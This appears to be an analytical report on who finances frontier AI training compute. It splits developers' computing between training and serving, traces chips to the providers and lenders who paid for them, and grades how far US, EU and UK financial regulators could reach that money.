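Including China can change a worldwide estimate considerably. Bank of America's figure for Chinese state money is 400 billion yuan, or about $56 billion. If all of it went to data centers, it would equal 11% of Morgan Stanley's figure for worldwide data-center spending in 2025. It could also account for almost two thirds of Morgan Stanley's "other capital," which averages about $88 billion a year.

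## Narrowing the estimate to frontier training

Most AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, and these developers use much of their computing to serve customers. Meta also needs AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, and Google assigned about half of its machine-learning computing to its cloud division in 2025. A company can therefore pay for a large share of all AI infrastructure but a much smaller share of frontier training.

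To narrow an estimate to frontier training, an analyst needs to know how each developer divides its computing, how much training it does compared with the others, and who paid for the chips it uses.

### Final runs, experiments and serving users

The final training run, which produces the model that users get, is a small part of the cost of developing it. Developers spend much more on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models they never release. All of this counts as frontier training compute, which Epoch calls R&D compute.

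The best-known breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used reports of the company's total computing costs and separately estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. R&D computing cost about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. They looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed their shares in January 2026. For the final runs, they used this formula:

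Cost = operations needed ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose training a model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, on chips that run at 25% of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run needs about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 each. For ordinary training, Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieve roughly 15–35% of their peak speed and cost $1.50–3 an hour. Under those assumptions, this run would cost between $3.6 million and $17 million.

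Final runs came to 9.6% of R&D computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The two Chinese companies together spent less than a tenth of what OpenAI did, so they are weak evidence about the frontier. Still, counting only final runs would miss more than three quarters of the cost at all three companies.

Epoch AI's newest splits between training and serving are for 2025. The OpenAI split comes from Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the Anthropic split comes from a separate Epoch analysis. Both rely on press reports of the companies' figures.

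| | Total computing cost | Training, including experiments | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $5 billion (74%) | About $1.8 billion (26%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About $8 billion (49%) | About $8.3 billion (51%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |

The two totals of $6.8 billion match by coincidence. OpenAI's serving costs are the total minus R&D. Epoch calculated Anthropic's from a reported gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of its $4.5 billion of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers. If that cost includes anything besides computing, the estimate is slightly too high.

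If final training runs used 10–23% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025, they cost $0.8–1.8 billion, or 5–11% of its total computing spending. The estimate can therefore change by a factor of five or more depending on how training is defined.

### How much of the training each developer does

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five frontier developers at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second. Each developer's weight is its training capacity (its total capacity multiplied by the share it uses for training) divided by the combined training capacity of all five.

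| Developer | Capacity, million H100 equivalents (90% range) | Used for training | Weight | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 63% | 26% | 19–37% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 50% | 23% | 18–27% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 75% | 20% | 13–29% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 60% | 19% | 14–25% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 75% | 12% | 11–14% |

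OpenAI, for example, has 0.87 million H100 equivalents for training (50% of 1.74 million). The five developers together have about 3.8 million, so OpenAI's weight is 23%. Each range in the last column comes from setting one developer's capacity to the low and high ends of Epoch's range while keeping the others at their medians.

These ranges are too narrow because they treat the training shares as certain. The shares for OpenAI and Anthropic follow their 2025 spending. DeepMind's is based on evidence, which Epoch considers weak, that it used around a million H100 equivalents for R&D. The 75% for Meta and SpaceXAI is an assumption, and lowering Meta's to 50% would reduce its weight from 20% to 14%. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has attributed about 40% of Google's total computing to DeepMind training. That share, about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, would raise DeepMind's weight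 to 33%, although Epoch notes that the estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement about its cloud division.

The capacity figures also differ in reliability. OpenAI disclosed that its computing drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this into chips and got nearly the same answer from OpenAI's cloud spending. Anthropic's figure starts from a leaked memo by OpenAI, its main rival, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind, Epoch estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, that 69% of them were running, and that DeepMind used 46% of those. Epoch says the last step involved "significant guesswork".

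The five developers had a total capacity of 6.1 million H100 equivalents. By then, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100 equivalents, and Google's own chips added 3.7 million. The developers' total would be about 37% of that combined capacity, and their training about 23%. These shares are too low because some of the chips had not yet been installed, but also too high because the comparison leaves out chips from Amazon, AMD and others.

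Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only the largest US developers, so the weights leave out Chinese developers. If Chinese developers did a tenth of the world's frontier training, each weight in the table would fall by a tenth, and the estimate would include Chinese state money.

An analyst also has to choose whether to weight labs by computing or by cost. In 2025 Anthropic's computing bill was 42% of OpenAI's, but by the end of the year its capacity was 68% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have grown mostly late in the year and paid less per chip. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's newest chips cost 44% less per hour to own and run than comparable Nvidia chips. If that discount applied to all of DeepMind's training and to no other lab's, DeepMind's weight would fall from 26% by computing to 17% by cost. Either method works if the analyst states which one was used, though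 computing is better for showing whose money training depends on and cost is better for breaking down the dollars spent.

The weights have changed in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 280,000 H100 equivalents. Those chips counted toward SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 and now count toward Anthropic, although SpaceX still owns them.

### From developers to providers

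The next step is to find out who supplies each developer's chips and how those suppliers raised the money. The capacity estimates in this table also come from Epoch.

| Developer | Providers | Shares at the end of 2025 | How the providers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Nearly all | Mostly its own cash in 2025, with more bonds and shares in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Mostly Microsoft | Cash at Microsoft, much more borrowing at the other two |
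| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, some cloud companies | About 91% Meta | Cash and bonds, with vehicles for some buildings |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | At least 42–59% Amazon | Mostly cash, with growing outside funding at both |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, some cloud companies | About 90% SpaceX | Pooled money from investors and other businesses |

Microsoft's share is inferred from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Cape Fear Advisors report that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. That is nearly $17 billion, slightly more than the whole $16.3 billion cloud bill, so some of it probably paid for things other than cloud services.

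The trace may need to go further, because providers also rent from each other. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI used some of CoreWeave's chips through Microsoft, the money for those chips came largely from CoreWeave's lenders. Stopping the trace at Microsoft would wrongly attribute that money to Microsoft's own cash.

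Amazon's share is a minimum because it covers only Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had Trainium chips equivalent to 500,000–700,000 H100s at two campuses, and Anthropic also rented other chips from Amazon.

In 2026, more of the providers rely on outside money. Anthropic has added SpaceX and CoreWeave as providers, and Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. Even DeepMind's computing may therefore no longer come entirely from Alphabet. Anthropic also plans its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic would be its own provider for any chips it buys for them, and its shareholders or lenders would appear directly in the breakdown.

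### The allocation formula

A source's share of frontier training is the sum, over every combination of developer and provider, of three numbers multiplied together:

S(k) = Σ over d and p of w(d) × a(d,p) × f(p,k)

- **w(d)** is developer d's weight.
- **a(d,p)** is provider p's share of that developer's computing.
- **f(p,k)** is source k's share of that provider's funding.

The weights must add up to 100%, and so must each developer's provider shares and each provider's funding shares. The results will then also add up to 100%.

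Three hypothetical developers get their chips in different ways. Developer A belongs to a cash-rich company and uses only that company's chips. Developer B rents chips from the same company and from a second hyperscaler with much more debt. Developer C gets most of its chips from a financing vehicle that borrowed money to buy them.

| Developer | Weight | From the cash-rich company | From the indebted hyperscaler | From the vehicle |
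|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 35% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

| Provider | Operating cash | Bonds | Private loans | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich company | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Indebted hyperscaler | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Vehicle | 0% | 0% | 85% | 15% |

For operating cash, A contributes 40% × 100% × 90% = 36%. B contributes 35% × 60% × 90% = 18.9% through the cash-rich company and 35% × 40% × 50% = 7% through the indebted one. C contributes 25% × 20% × 90% = 4.5%. Doing the same for the other sources gives the full split.

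| Developer | Operating cash | Bonds | Private loans | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| B | 25.9% | 7.7% | 0% | 1.4% | 35% |
| C | 4.5% | 0.5% | 17.0% | 3.0% | 25% |
| All | 66.4% | 12.2% | 17.0% | 4.4% | 100% |

Now suppose the cash-rich company accounts for 80% of all AI capex, the indebted hyperscaler for 12% and the vehicle for 8%. Private loans would fund only 6.8% of all AI capex, compared with 17% of frontier training, because the vehicle builds only for C, while the cash-rich company also buys chips for advertising and ordinary cloud customers. Using the general figure for training would understate private lenders' share by more than half. It could also overstate their share, for example if they mainly fund data centers that train no frontier models.

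The formula assumes that a provider's average funding mix applies to every customer, which can be badly wrong. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI, so debt may fund a larger share of OpenAI's chips than of Oracle's spending as a whole. If a loan paid for one developer's capacity, the analyst should treat that project as a separate provider and remove it from the parent company's mix.

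The estimate also assumes that a developer uses the same mix of chips for training as for serving users. Suppose C trained only on the vehicle's chips and served customers on the cash-rich company's. C's provider share for the vehicle would rise from 80% to 100%, and the share of all training funded by private loans would rise from 17% to 21%.

### Who financed the chips and who pays the rent

Five data-center projects for Anthropic show why these are separate questions. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that their project companies had raised about $15.2 billion of debt to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. For one project, Lake Mariner, lenders provided $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest to companies set up by the developer TeraWulf. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings as TeraWulf finishes them, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has promised support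 if Fluidstack defaults.

Lenders therefore financed most or all of the construction, and Anthropic's payments will let them recover their money. If Anthropic makes those payments with money from its customers, customers will later pay for the use of the buildings.

Suppose a vehicle buys $10 billion of chips and leases them to a developer for five years at $2.6 billion a year. The rent totals $13 billion, which repays the cost of the chips and leaves $3 billion in interest and profit for lenders and owners. An analyst can count $10 billion when the vehicle buys the chips or $2.6 billion in each year of the lease. Counting both gives $23 billion over the five years for $10 billion of chips.

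The allocation formula estimates who financed the chips. To estimate who pays the rent on them, the analyst has to divide a different total, the year's computing bills, among the sources of that money, mainly customers and the developer's investors. A developer inside a larger company may pay no rent, in which case the analyst has to use the chips' yearly cost instead.

Chips and buildings often have different funders too. The vehicle behind Anthropic's chips arranged $34.5 billion of debt for a little over 1 gigawatt, while the five building projects borrowed about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. If this borrowing roughly matches the cost, chips would be 76% of the total and buildings 24%, close to the usual rule of thumb. The figures leave out any equity, but they are a reasonable way to weight the two funders when a developer's chips sit in someone else's building.

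Lenders pay out the chip money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so an estimate for 2026 should include only part of the $34.5 billion. Epoch expects lenders to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

### How much of the bill customers now pay

Customers covered all of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and the table below shows how the margin has changed. The figures are from the company's securities filings, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and in *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. The computing costs for the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from the half-year total and Sacra's ratio for the second quarter.

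| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure costs | Revenue ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 0.58 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.7 |

The ratio fell in the third quarter mainly because Anthropic used $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The $5 billion was about half of the quarter's computing costs. Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter, but over the first nine months of 2026 its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

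Anthropic counts the full amount of sales made through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as revenue, although those companies keep a portion. OpenAI has estimated that its own accounting method would cut Anthropic's revenue by about a quarter. That would leave around $12.7 billion in the third quarter, still more than the computing bill.

OpenAI's customers do not yet seem to cover its computing costs. Its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion equaled 80% of its cloud costs. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal* as saying that the company "remains far off from profitability". *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay.

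OpenAI's computing bill for the quarter is not public, but these figures put limits on it. Revenue plus the loss gives adjusted costs of $20.9 billion. Even if all of that were computing, revenue would have covered 48% of it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Revenue of $10 billion would cover 80% of that average. Since OpenAI's spending is growing, its third-quarter bill may have been above the average, so revenue probably covered between 48% and 80% of it. Investors' money, including what OpenAI raised earlier in the year, presumably paid most of the rest.

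These ratios apply revenue to all computing at once. For training, an analyst could instead assume that customer revenue first pays for the computing that serves customers, and that only the rest goes to training.

| 2025 | Revenue | Minus serving costs | Training costs | Share of training that customers could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | $4.8 billion left | $8 billion | 60% |
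| Anthropic | $4.5 billion | $1.8 billion left | $4.1 billion | 44% |

Both shares are upper limits because they assume that no revenue goes to salaries or other costs. They are also lower than the 80% and 66% that revenue would cover if it were spread evenly across all computing, so the rule makes training look more dependent on investors. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded all its computing costs by $14.4 billion, so it covered training under either rule.

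That may not last. Anthropic has commitments of $69.8 billion due in the year from October 2026, almost all of them for computing and infrastructure. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $67.8 billion. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, which would exceed the commitments by about 15%, before wages and any further computing. Anthropic must keep growing quickly or use its investors' money.

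Customers' payments also do not replace the lenders in the allocation formula, because Anthropic's customers can cover all of the rent in the same quarter that lenders are paying for the next batch of chips.

### Chips that switch between training and serving

A developer can train a model on a group of chips and later use the same chips to serve customers. Training fell from about 74% of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 to about half in 2025. The 2025 figure may already be out of date, and no loan agreement specifies how the developer must use the chips.

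Developers cannot move all of their computing this way. When Amazon or Google hosts Anthropic's models for its own customers, Anthropic may be unable to reassign those chips to research. Epoch thinks such hosting used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. For OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting may have used up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet, though Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's capacity probably excludes it. An estimate of how much computing could go to training should exclude these chips.

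Some computing is also hard to classify as either training or serving users. In reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good answers, the model generates huge numbers of answers, so the chips do much the same work as when they serve users. Developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. Epoch's capacity estimates count all the chips available to a developer, including idle ones, so they don't show how the developer used them.

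Loans make the problem worse because they last for years. Suppose a vehicle borrows $8.5 billion to buy $10 billion of chips for a developer, which uses 80% of them for training in the first year, 60% in the second, 40% in the third, 20% in the fourth and none in the fifth. Based on the first-year share, $6.8 billion of the loan financed training. The average share over the five years is 40%, which gives $3.4 billion. The first-year figure is better for estimating who makes today's training possible, while the average better describes what the whole loan paid for.

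A change in training shares affects the dollar amount more predictably than the percentages. If all three invented developers cut training from 60% of their computing to 40%, funding for training would fall by a third, but each source would still provide the same share. If only C cut its training share, from 60% to 30%, its weight in the estimate would drop from 25% to 14%. Private loans would then fund about 10% of frontier training instead of 17%, even with no change in lending.

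## Working out how much regulators could reach

Several financial regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain have power over the banks, insurers and funds that pay for AI developers' computing, though none has the job of deciding how much computing a developer may buy. To estimate regulatory reach, an analyst sorts the sources in a funding breakdown by the strongest power a financial regulator has over each one, then adds up the shares. The estimate depends mostly on how strong a power must be to count.

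### Four grades of reach

- **Limitable:** a supervisor can limit how much the lender puts at risk. Banks belong here, as do insurers that buy data-center debt directly.
- **Dependent:** supervisors have little direct control over the lender, but it gets part of its money from supervised banks or insurers. Private credit funds are the main example.
- **Disclosure-only:** the seller must give investors accurate information, but the regulator can't refuse the sale because a project is too large or too risky. This covers corporate bonds, public shares and, with one extra rule, securitized debt.
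- **Largely beyond reach:** financial regulators have almost no say. This covers company cash, foreign state money and most venture capital.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators set capital requirements and cap exposure to one borrower | The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest euro-area banks under similar EU rules | The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, applies similar rules |
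| Insurers | State regulators set capital requirements and limit holdings of one issuer | National supervisors apply capital charges that depend on the asset | The Prudential Regulation Authority applies similar charges |
| Private credit funds | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects confidential reports, and the law caps borrowing at some fund types | National regulators enforce a cap on lending funds' leverage | The Financial Conduct Authority supervises managers and can limit a fund's leverage |
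| Bonds and shares | The SEC enforces disclosure and fraud rules | National regulators approve prospectuses | The Financial Conduct Authority enforces disclosure rules |
| Company cash | No power over how a company spends it | The same | The same |

Regulators' power is limited even over banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. Its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) explains that bank lending to credit funds falls under the Basel Framework, the international standard for bank rules, which covers minimum capital and large exposures. The framework's standard limit on a bank's exposure to one borrower or connected group is 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. A bank with $250 billion of Tier 1 capital could therefore lend $62.5 billion to a single hyperscaler, more than twice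 the debt of Meta's Hyperion campus. Ten such banks could lend it $625 billion. The limit does little to restrain lending to a whole industry because it is designed to protect each bank from the failure of one borrower.

Financial regulators have no authority over foreign state money, but governments can still restrict it. In the United States, a committee chaired by the Treasury can recommend that the president block a foreign investment on national security grounds. Britain and most EU countries have similar reviews. An analyst should list these powers separately because they don't involve bank capital or disclosure.

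### From 5% to 40%

Estimates usually start from Morgan Stanley's July 2025 split, which includes bank loans in its 12% for other capital and doesn't list them separately. The table adds one kind of money at a time to show how the result grows, dividing each total by the $2.9 trillion that Morgan Stanley expected data centers to cost from 2025 to 2028.

| What counts as within reach | Running total | Share of spending |
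|---|---|---|
| Securitized debt | $150 billion | 5% |
| Plus private credit | $950 billion | 33% |
| Plus corporate bonds | $1,150 billion | 40% |
| Plus bank loans, if they are a third of other capital | $1,267 billion | 44% |
| Plus the rest of other capital | $1,500 billion | 52% |

The lowest figure, 5%, counts only the row in which a financial rule applies to the deal itself, whoever buys the debt. US, EU and UK rules generally require the sponsor of a securitization to keep at least 5% of the risk, which would be about $7.5 billion on $150 billion of debt. The requirement gives sponsors a reason to be careful but doesn't limit how much they sell, so a regulator couldn't stop even the amount in the lowest figure.

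The 40% counts all credit in the split, which regulators can reach in two very different ways. Private credit, at 28% of spending, depends to some degree on supervised institutions. Regulators can reach bonds and securitized debt, at 12%, only through disclosure.

Adding bank loans raises the total by 4 percentage points if they make up a third of other capital, which is only an assumption. They can't add more than 12 points, because other capital is only 12% of spending. The private credit row probably includes some bank lending already, since Patkar and colleagues based it partly on construction loans from banks. If banks supply $200 billion of the $800 billion in that row, the total would stay at 40%, but 7% of spending would move from dependent to limitable.

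Public share sales make less difference. Alphabet's sale for general purposes and the $35 billion sale Meta launched come to about $80 billion. If that money replaced some of the hyperscalers' cash, the total would rise from 40% to 42%, and all of the increase would be disclosure-only.

### What banks and insurers have at stake

The largest figure for bank exposure comes from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, which puts the biggest US banks' combined exposure at nearly $1 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). The total includes loans and credit lines to technology giants and data-center developers, and also to utilities, private credit vehicles and AI project companies.

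That figure is too broad to use as a funding share. A loan to a utility may pay for power lines that serve homes, and a credit line to Microsoft may never pay for a chip. The figure is also a stock, so dividing it by a year's capex would be misleading. It does show that US supervisors can already see a large group of AI-related borrowers. The Federal Reserve checks these exposures in its annual stress test, according to EconoTimes.

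Supervisors know least about lending through other institutions. Banks' commitments to other financial institutions passed $2.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. At the Federal Reserve's October meeting, several policymakers worried that supervisors' data "may not fully capture banks' indirect exposure", including credit lines to private credit funds. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston also found that bank lending to private credit was growing and that information about it was limited.

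The FSB tried to measure these links internationally. Its members' data show about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, while commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion. The FSB (2026) presents this range as a sign of poor data. The euro-area figure comes from 12 banks and leaves out undrawn credit, and the UK figure is probably too low. One private estimate in the report is higher still, at $546 billion, though it uses a slightly broader definition. It includes $300 billion of drawn loans at the largest US banks, $155 billion undrawn, and $91 billion from US branches of European banks.

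These figures suggest that banks supply roughly 11–33% of private credit. The FSB puts total private credit at $1.5–2 trillion. The low end is the members' $220 billion divided by the higher total, and the high end is $500 billion, the top of the commercial range, divided by the lower total. The estimate excludes the $546 billion figure because it uses a broader definition. If the same range applied to the $800 billion of private credit in the Morgan Stanley split, banks would supply $88–267 billion of it, or 3–9% of all data-center spending. Adding the 4% for direct bank loans brings the share of spending that bank supervisors could restrict to 7–13%, a far better estimate than 40%.

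The 3–9% figure is probably too high in one respect, because it counts unused credit lines as money already lent. Many of these lines are also short-term, and funds use them to make loans before collecting money from their investors. A more basic problem is that the FSB counted lending to medium-sized companies, and the share could be quite different for a $10 billion data center.

Insurers and pension funds supply part of the remaining money. According to the FSB, they make up 43% of investors in euro-area private debt funds. If they provided the same share of the money AI lenders raise from investors, they would fund another 8–11% of all data-center spending. Insurance supervisors could influence only part of that. Pension regulators generally require trustees to diversify and act prudently, without limiting how much they invest in AI or private credit.

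State oversight of US insurers also has gaps. *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* (Berry, 2026) reports that life insurers have moved long-term obligations to offshore reinsurers and to their own subsidiaries, which makes it harder for states to judge whether the insurers can pay claims. According to the FSB, insurers backed by private equity firms now control nearly $900 billion of US insurance liabilities, up from $67 billion in 2012. Some of these insurers invest in structured debt that their own private equity sponsor manages. Insurers' capital charges often depend on credit ratings, and the FSB cites reports that smaller agencies have inflated ratings of private loans.

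### Who would lose money first

In a stress test described by Chicago Booth, Hepp estimates that credit losses would be $60–140 billion if investors sharply lowered their valuation of AI, or about 6–13% of the $1.07 trillion of debt in Hepp's map. Private credit funds and vehicles that specialize in AI infrastructure would take the first permanent losses. These would pass to the pension plans and endowments that invest in the funds, to insurers owned by private equity firms, and to investors in business development companies, which are US funds that lend to smaller companies. Banks mostly hold senior debt, so other investors would take losses before them.

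The ECB reached a similar result for Europe. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books*, a secondary summary, reports a May 2026 scenario in which disappointing AI revenue caused pension funds to lose 5–6% of their assets, insurers about 4% of theirs, and banks at most 1.3% of their equity. Banks' losses are even smaller by comparison when measured against assets, because a bank's equity is small relative to its assets. If equity were 7% of assets, banks would lose about 0.1% of their assets. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) from November also found that euro-area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but warned that losses could reach them through other financial institutions.

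Most of bank supervisors' powers exist to protect banks and the financial system. If banks hold the safest part of the debt, supervisors have less reason and less legal basis to restrict the lending, so it is harder to use bank rules to influence AI.

### The same 40% with weaker powers behind it

In Bahure's split for 2026, credit also funds 40% of spending, but more than half of that credit is bonds, compared with about a sixth in the Morgan Stanley split. The next table divides the 18% of spending funded by other credit among the grades in the same proportions as the non-bond debt in Hepp's map, with all project finance counted as bank lending. The last column uses the invented mix of three developers from the section on frontier training.

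| Grade | Morgan Stanley, 2025–28 | 2026 mix | Invented training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitable | 4% | 8% | None |
| Dependent | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| Disclosure-only | 12% | 24% | 17% |
| Largely beyond reach | 56% | 60% | 66% |

In the 2026 column, regulators have only disclosure powers over 24 of the 40 percentage points. Limitable money makes up at most 8%, because bond funds also buy project debt, as they did with Hyperion. The split between limitable and dependent money is rough because Hepp's proportions describe debt already owed, not one year's new loans.

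Bahure's figures date from May and are now too low. The five hyperscalers' capex may exceed $800 billion in 2026, and estimates of their bond sales range from $228 billion to $296 billion. If Bahure's $140 billion of off-balance-sheet projects is unchanged, credit would cover 39–46% of capex and those projects combined. Including $80 billion of public shares would raise that to 48–55%. Regulators would have only the weakest power over nearly all of the additional credit because, according to 樊, investment-grade technology companies issued most of the new debt.

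The attribution rule matters even more. If the rule assumes that operating cash pays for capex first, Bahure's credit share falls from 40% to 18%, even though regulators' powers don't change.

Dependent money makes up 17% of the invented training mix but 6.8% of the same companies' spending on all AI, so an estimate based on all AI spending could understate how much frontier training regulators can reach.

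There isn't enough public data to do this calculation in full for real developers, but the capacity figures give an upper limit for OpenAI. It did an estimated 23% of frontier training at the end of 2025, and Microsoft appears to have supplied most of its computing. Oracle and CoreWeave, the providers that borrow heavily, therefore supplied less than half. Even if lenders had paid for all of those chips, they would have funded less than 12% of frontier training through this route. The figure could be higher because Microsoft rents some of its capacity from CoreWeave, and lenders have since financed much more computing for OpenAI and Anthropic.

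### Seeing, pricing and stopping

A regulator may be able to see a loan but not make it more expensive, or make it more expensive but not prevent it.

| Money | See it | Change its price | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | Yes, through reports and examinations | Yes, through capital requirements | Above exposure limits, or if a bank lends unsafely |
| Insurers' holdings | Mostly, but less well offshore | Yes, through capital charges | Above issuer limits where they exist |
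| Private credit | Partly | Mainly through the banks and insurers behind it | Rarely, though leverage caps limit its size |
| Public bonds and shares | Yes | Not directly | Only for missing or misleading disclosure |
| Company cash | After the company spends it | No | No |

On the hypothetical $40 billion campus, $3.2 billion of the private credit fund's $8 billion loan supported frontier training. If the fund had borrowed half of the $8 billion from banks, a bank supervisor would see a $4 billion loan to a credit fund. The supervisor might not learn which campus the loan paid for, and no standard bank report would show that 40% of the chips trained frontier models. Regulators could therefore target loans to credit funds or loans for data centers, but would find it very hard to target frontier training.

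To make the loan more expensive, the supervisor could require more capital. Bank rules give each loan a risk weight, a percentage that determines how much of it counts when they calculate required capital. The FSB notes that some banks treat loans to credit funds as securitizations, which lowers the risk weight. If the weight rose from 20% to 100% and the bank had to hold capital equal to 12% of weighted loans, the calculation would be:

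1. Capital before: $4 billion × 20% × 12% = $96 million.
2. Capital after: $4 billion × 100% × 12% = $480 million.
3. Extra capital: $384 million.
4. Extra yearly cost, if shareholders' money costs 8 percentage points more than borrowed money: about $31 million.

The bank's capital requirement would be five times as high, yet passing on the whole cost would add only 2.6% to the hyperscaler's $1.2 billion annual rent. That increase is unlikely to stop anyone from building a data center they expect to fill. Central banks can affect prices much more by raising interest rates, but higher rates affect every borrower in the economy.

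Stopping the loan would take a stronger rule. US law already limits a business development company's borrowing to about twice its equity. EU rules that apply from April 2026 limit a closed-end lending fund's total exposure to three times its net assets, though older funds have extra time to comply. These caps restrict how much a fund can lend with a given amount of investors' money, but they don't prevent investors from putting in more.

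### What the law would permit

Vamvakidis and Wu make the most direct proposal so far, calling for capital and concentration requirements on banks' exposures to AI and private credit. They base their case partly on the IMF's adverse scenario, in which banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below their capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier.

EU law comes closest to allowing this today. Authorities can require banks to hold extra capital against exposures to a particular sector, and a national government can tighten large-exposure limits if it shows a serious risk to the financial system. France did so in 2018, when it capped its largest banks' exposure to any one large, highly indebted French company at 5% of their capital. A similar cap could cover AI companies with heavy debts, but not a hyperscaler with little debt.

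The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can order higher capital requirements for lending to commercial property and to other parts of the financial sector. That could cover many loans for data-center buildings and loans to credit funds, but not ordinary loans to technology companies. British authorities are still gathering information, partly through a Bank of England exercise on how private markets would respond to stress. PwC's *FSB turns spotlight on private credit interconnections* (2026) describes the exercise and notes that the FSB report proposed no new rules.

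US regulators have no existing capital buffer that targets a single industry. The Federal Reserve could change risk weights through a formal rule, or include a collapse in AI investment in its stress test, whose results help set each large bank's capital requirement. Lichtenberg reports that Fed staff have begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a boom to a disappointment, but this modeling doesn't itself change how much capital banks must hold. The SEC can halt a bond sale if the disclosures are misleading, but it has no authority to block a sale with accurate disclosures just because it dislikes the project.

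In all three places, the purpose of a rule matters. A regulator could justify a limit on AI lending by showing that losses might threaten banks or the financial system. If its stated aim were to slow frontier training, a court would probably find that it had exceeded its powers, unless lawmakers had given it that task. Officials don't currently describe the danger as urgent. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said in October that private credit did not seem to add to the risks facing the financial system, but that more information was needed (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

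### Would borrowers find the money elsewhere?

If borrowers can replace the funding that a regulator can reach, the regulator may have little influence. Analysts disagree about how easily borrowers could replace it.

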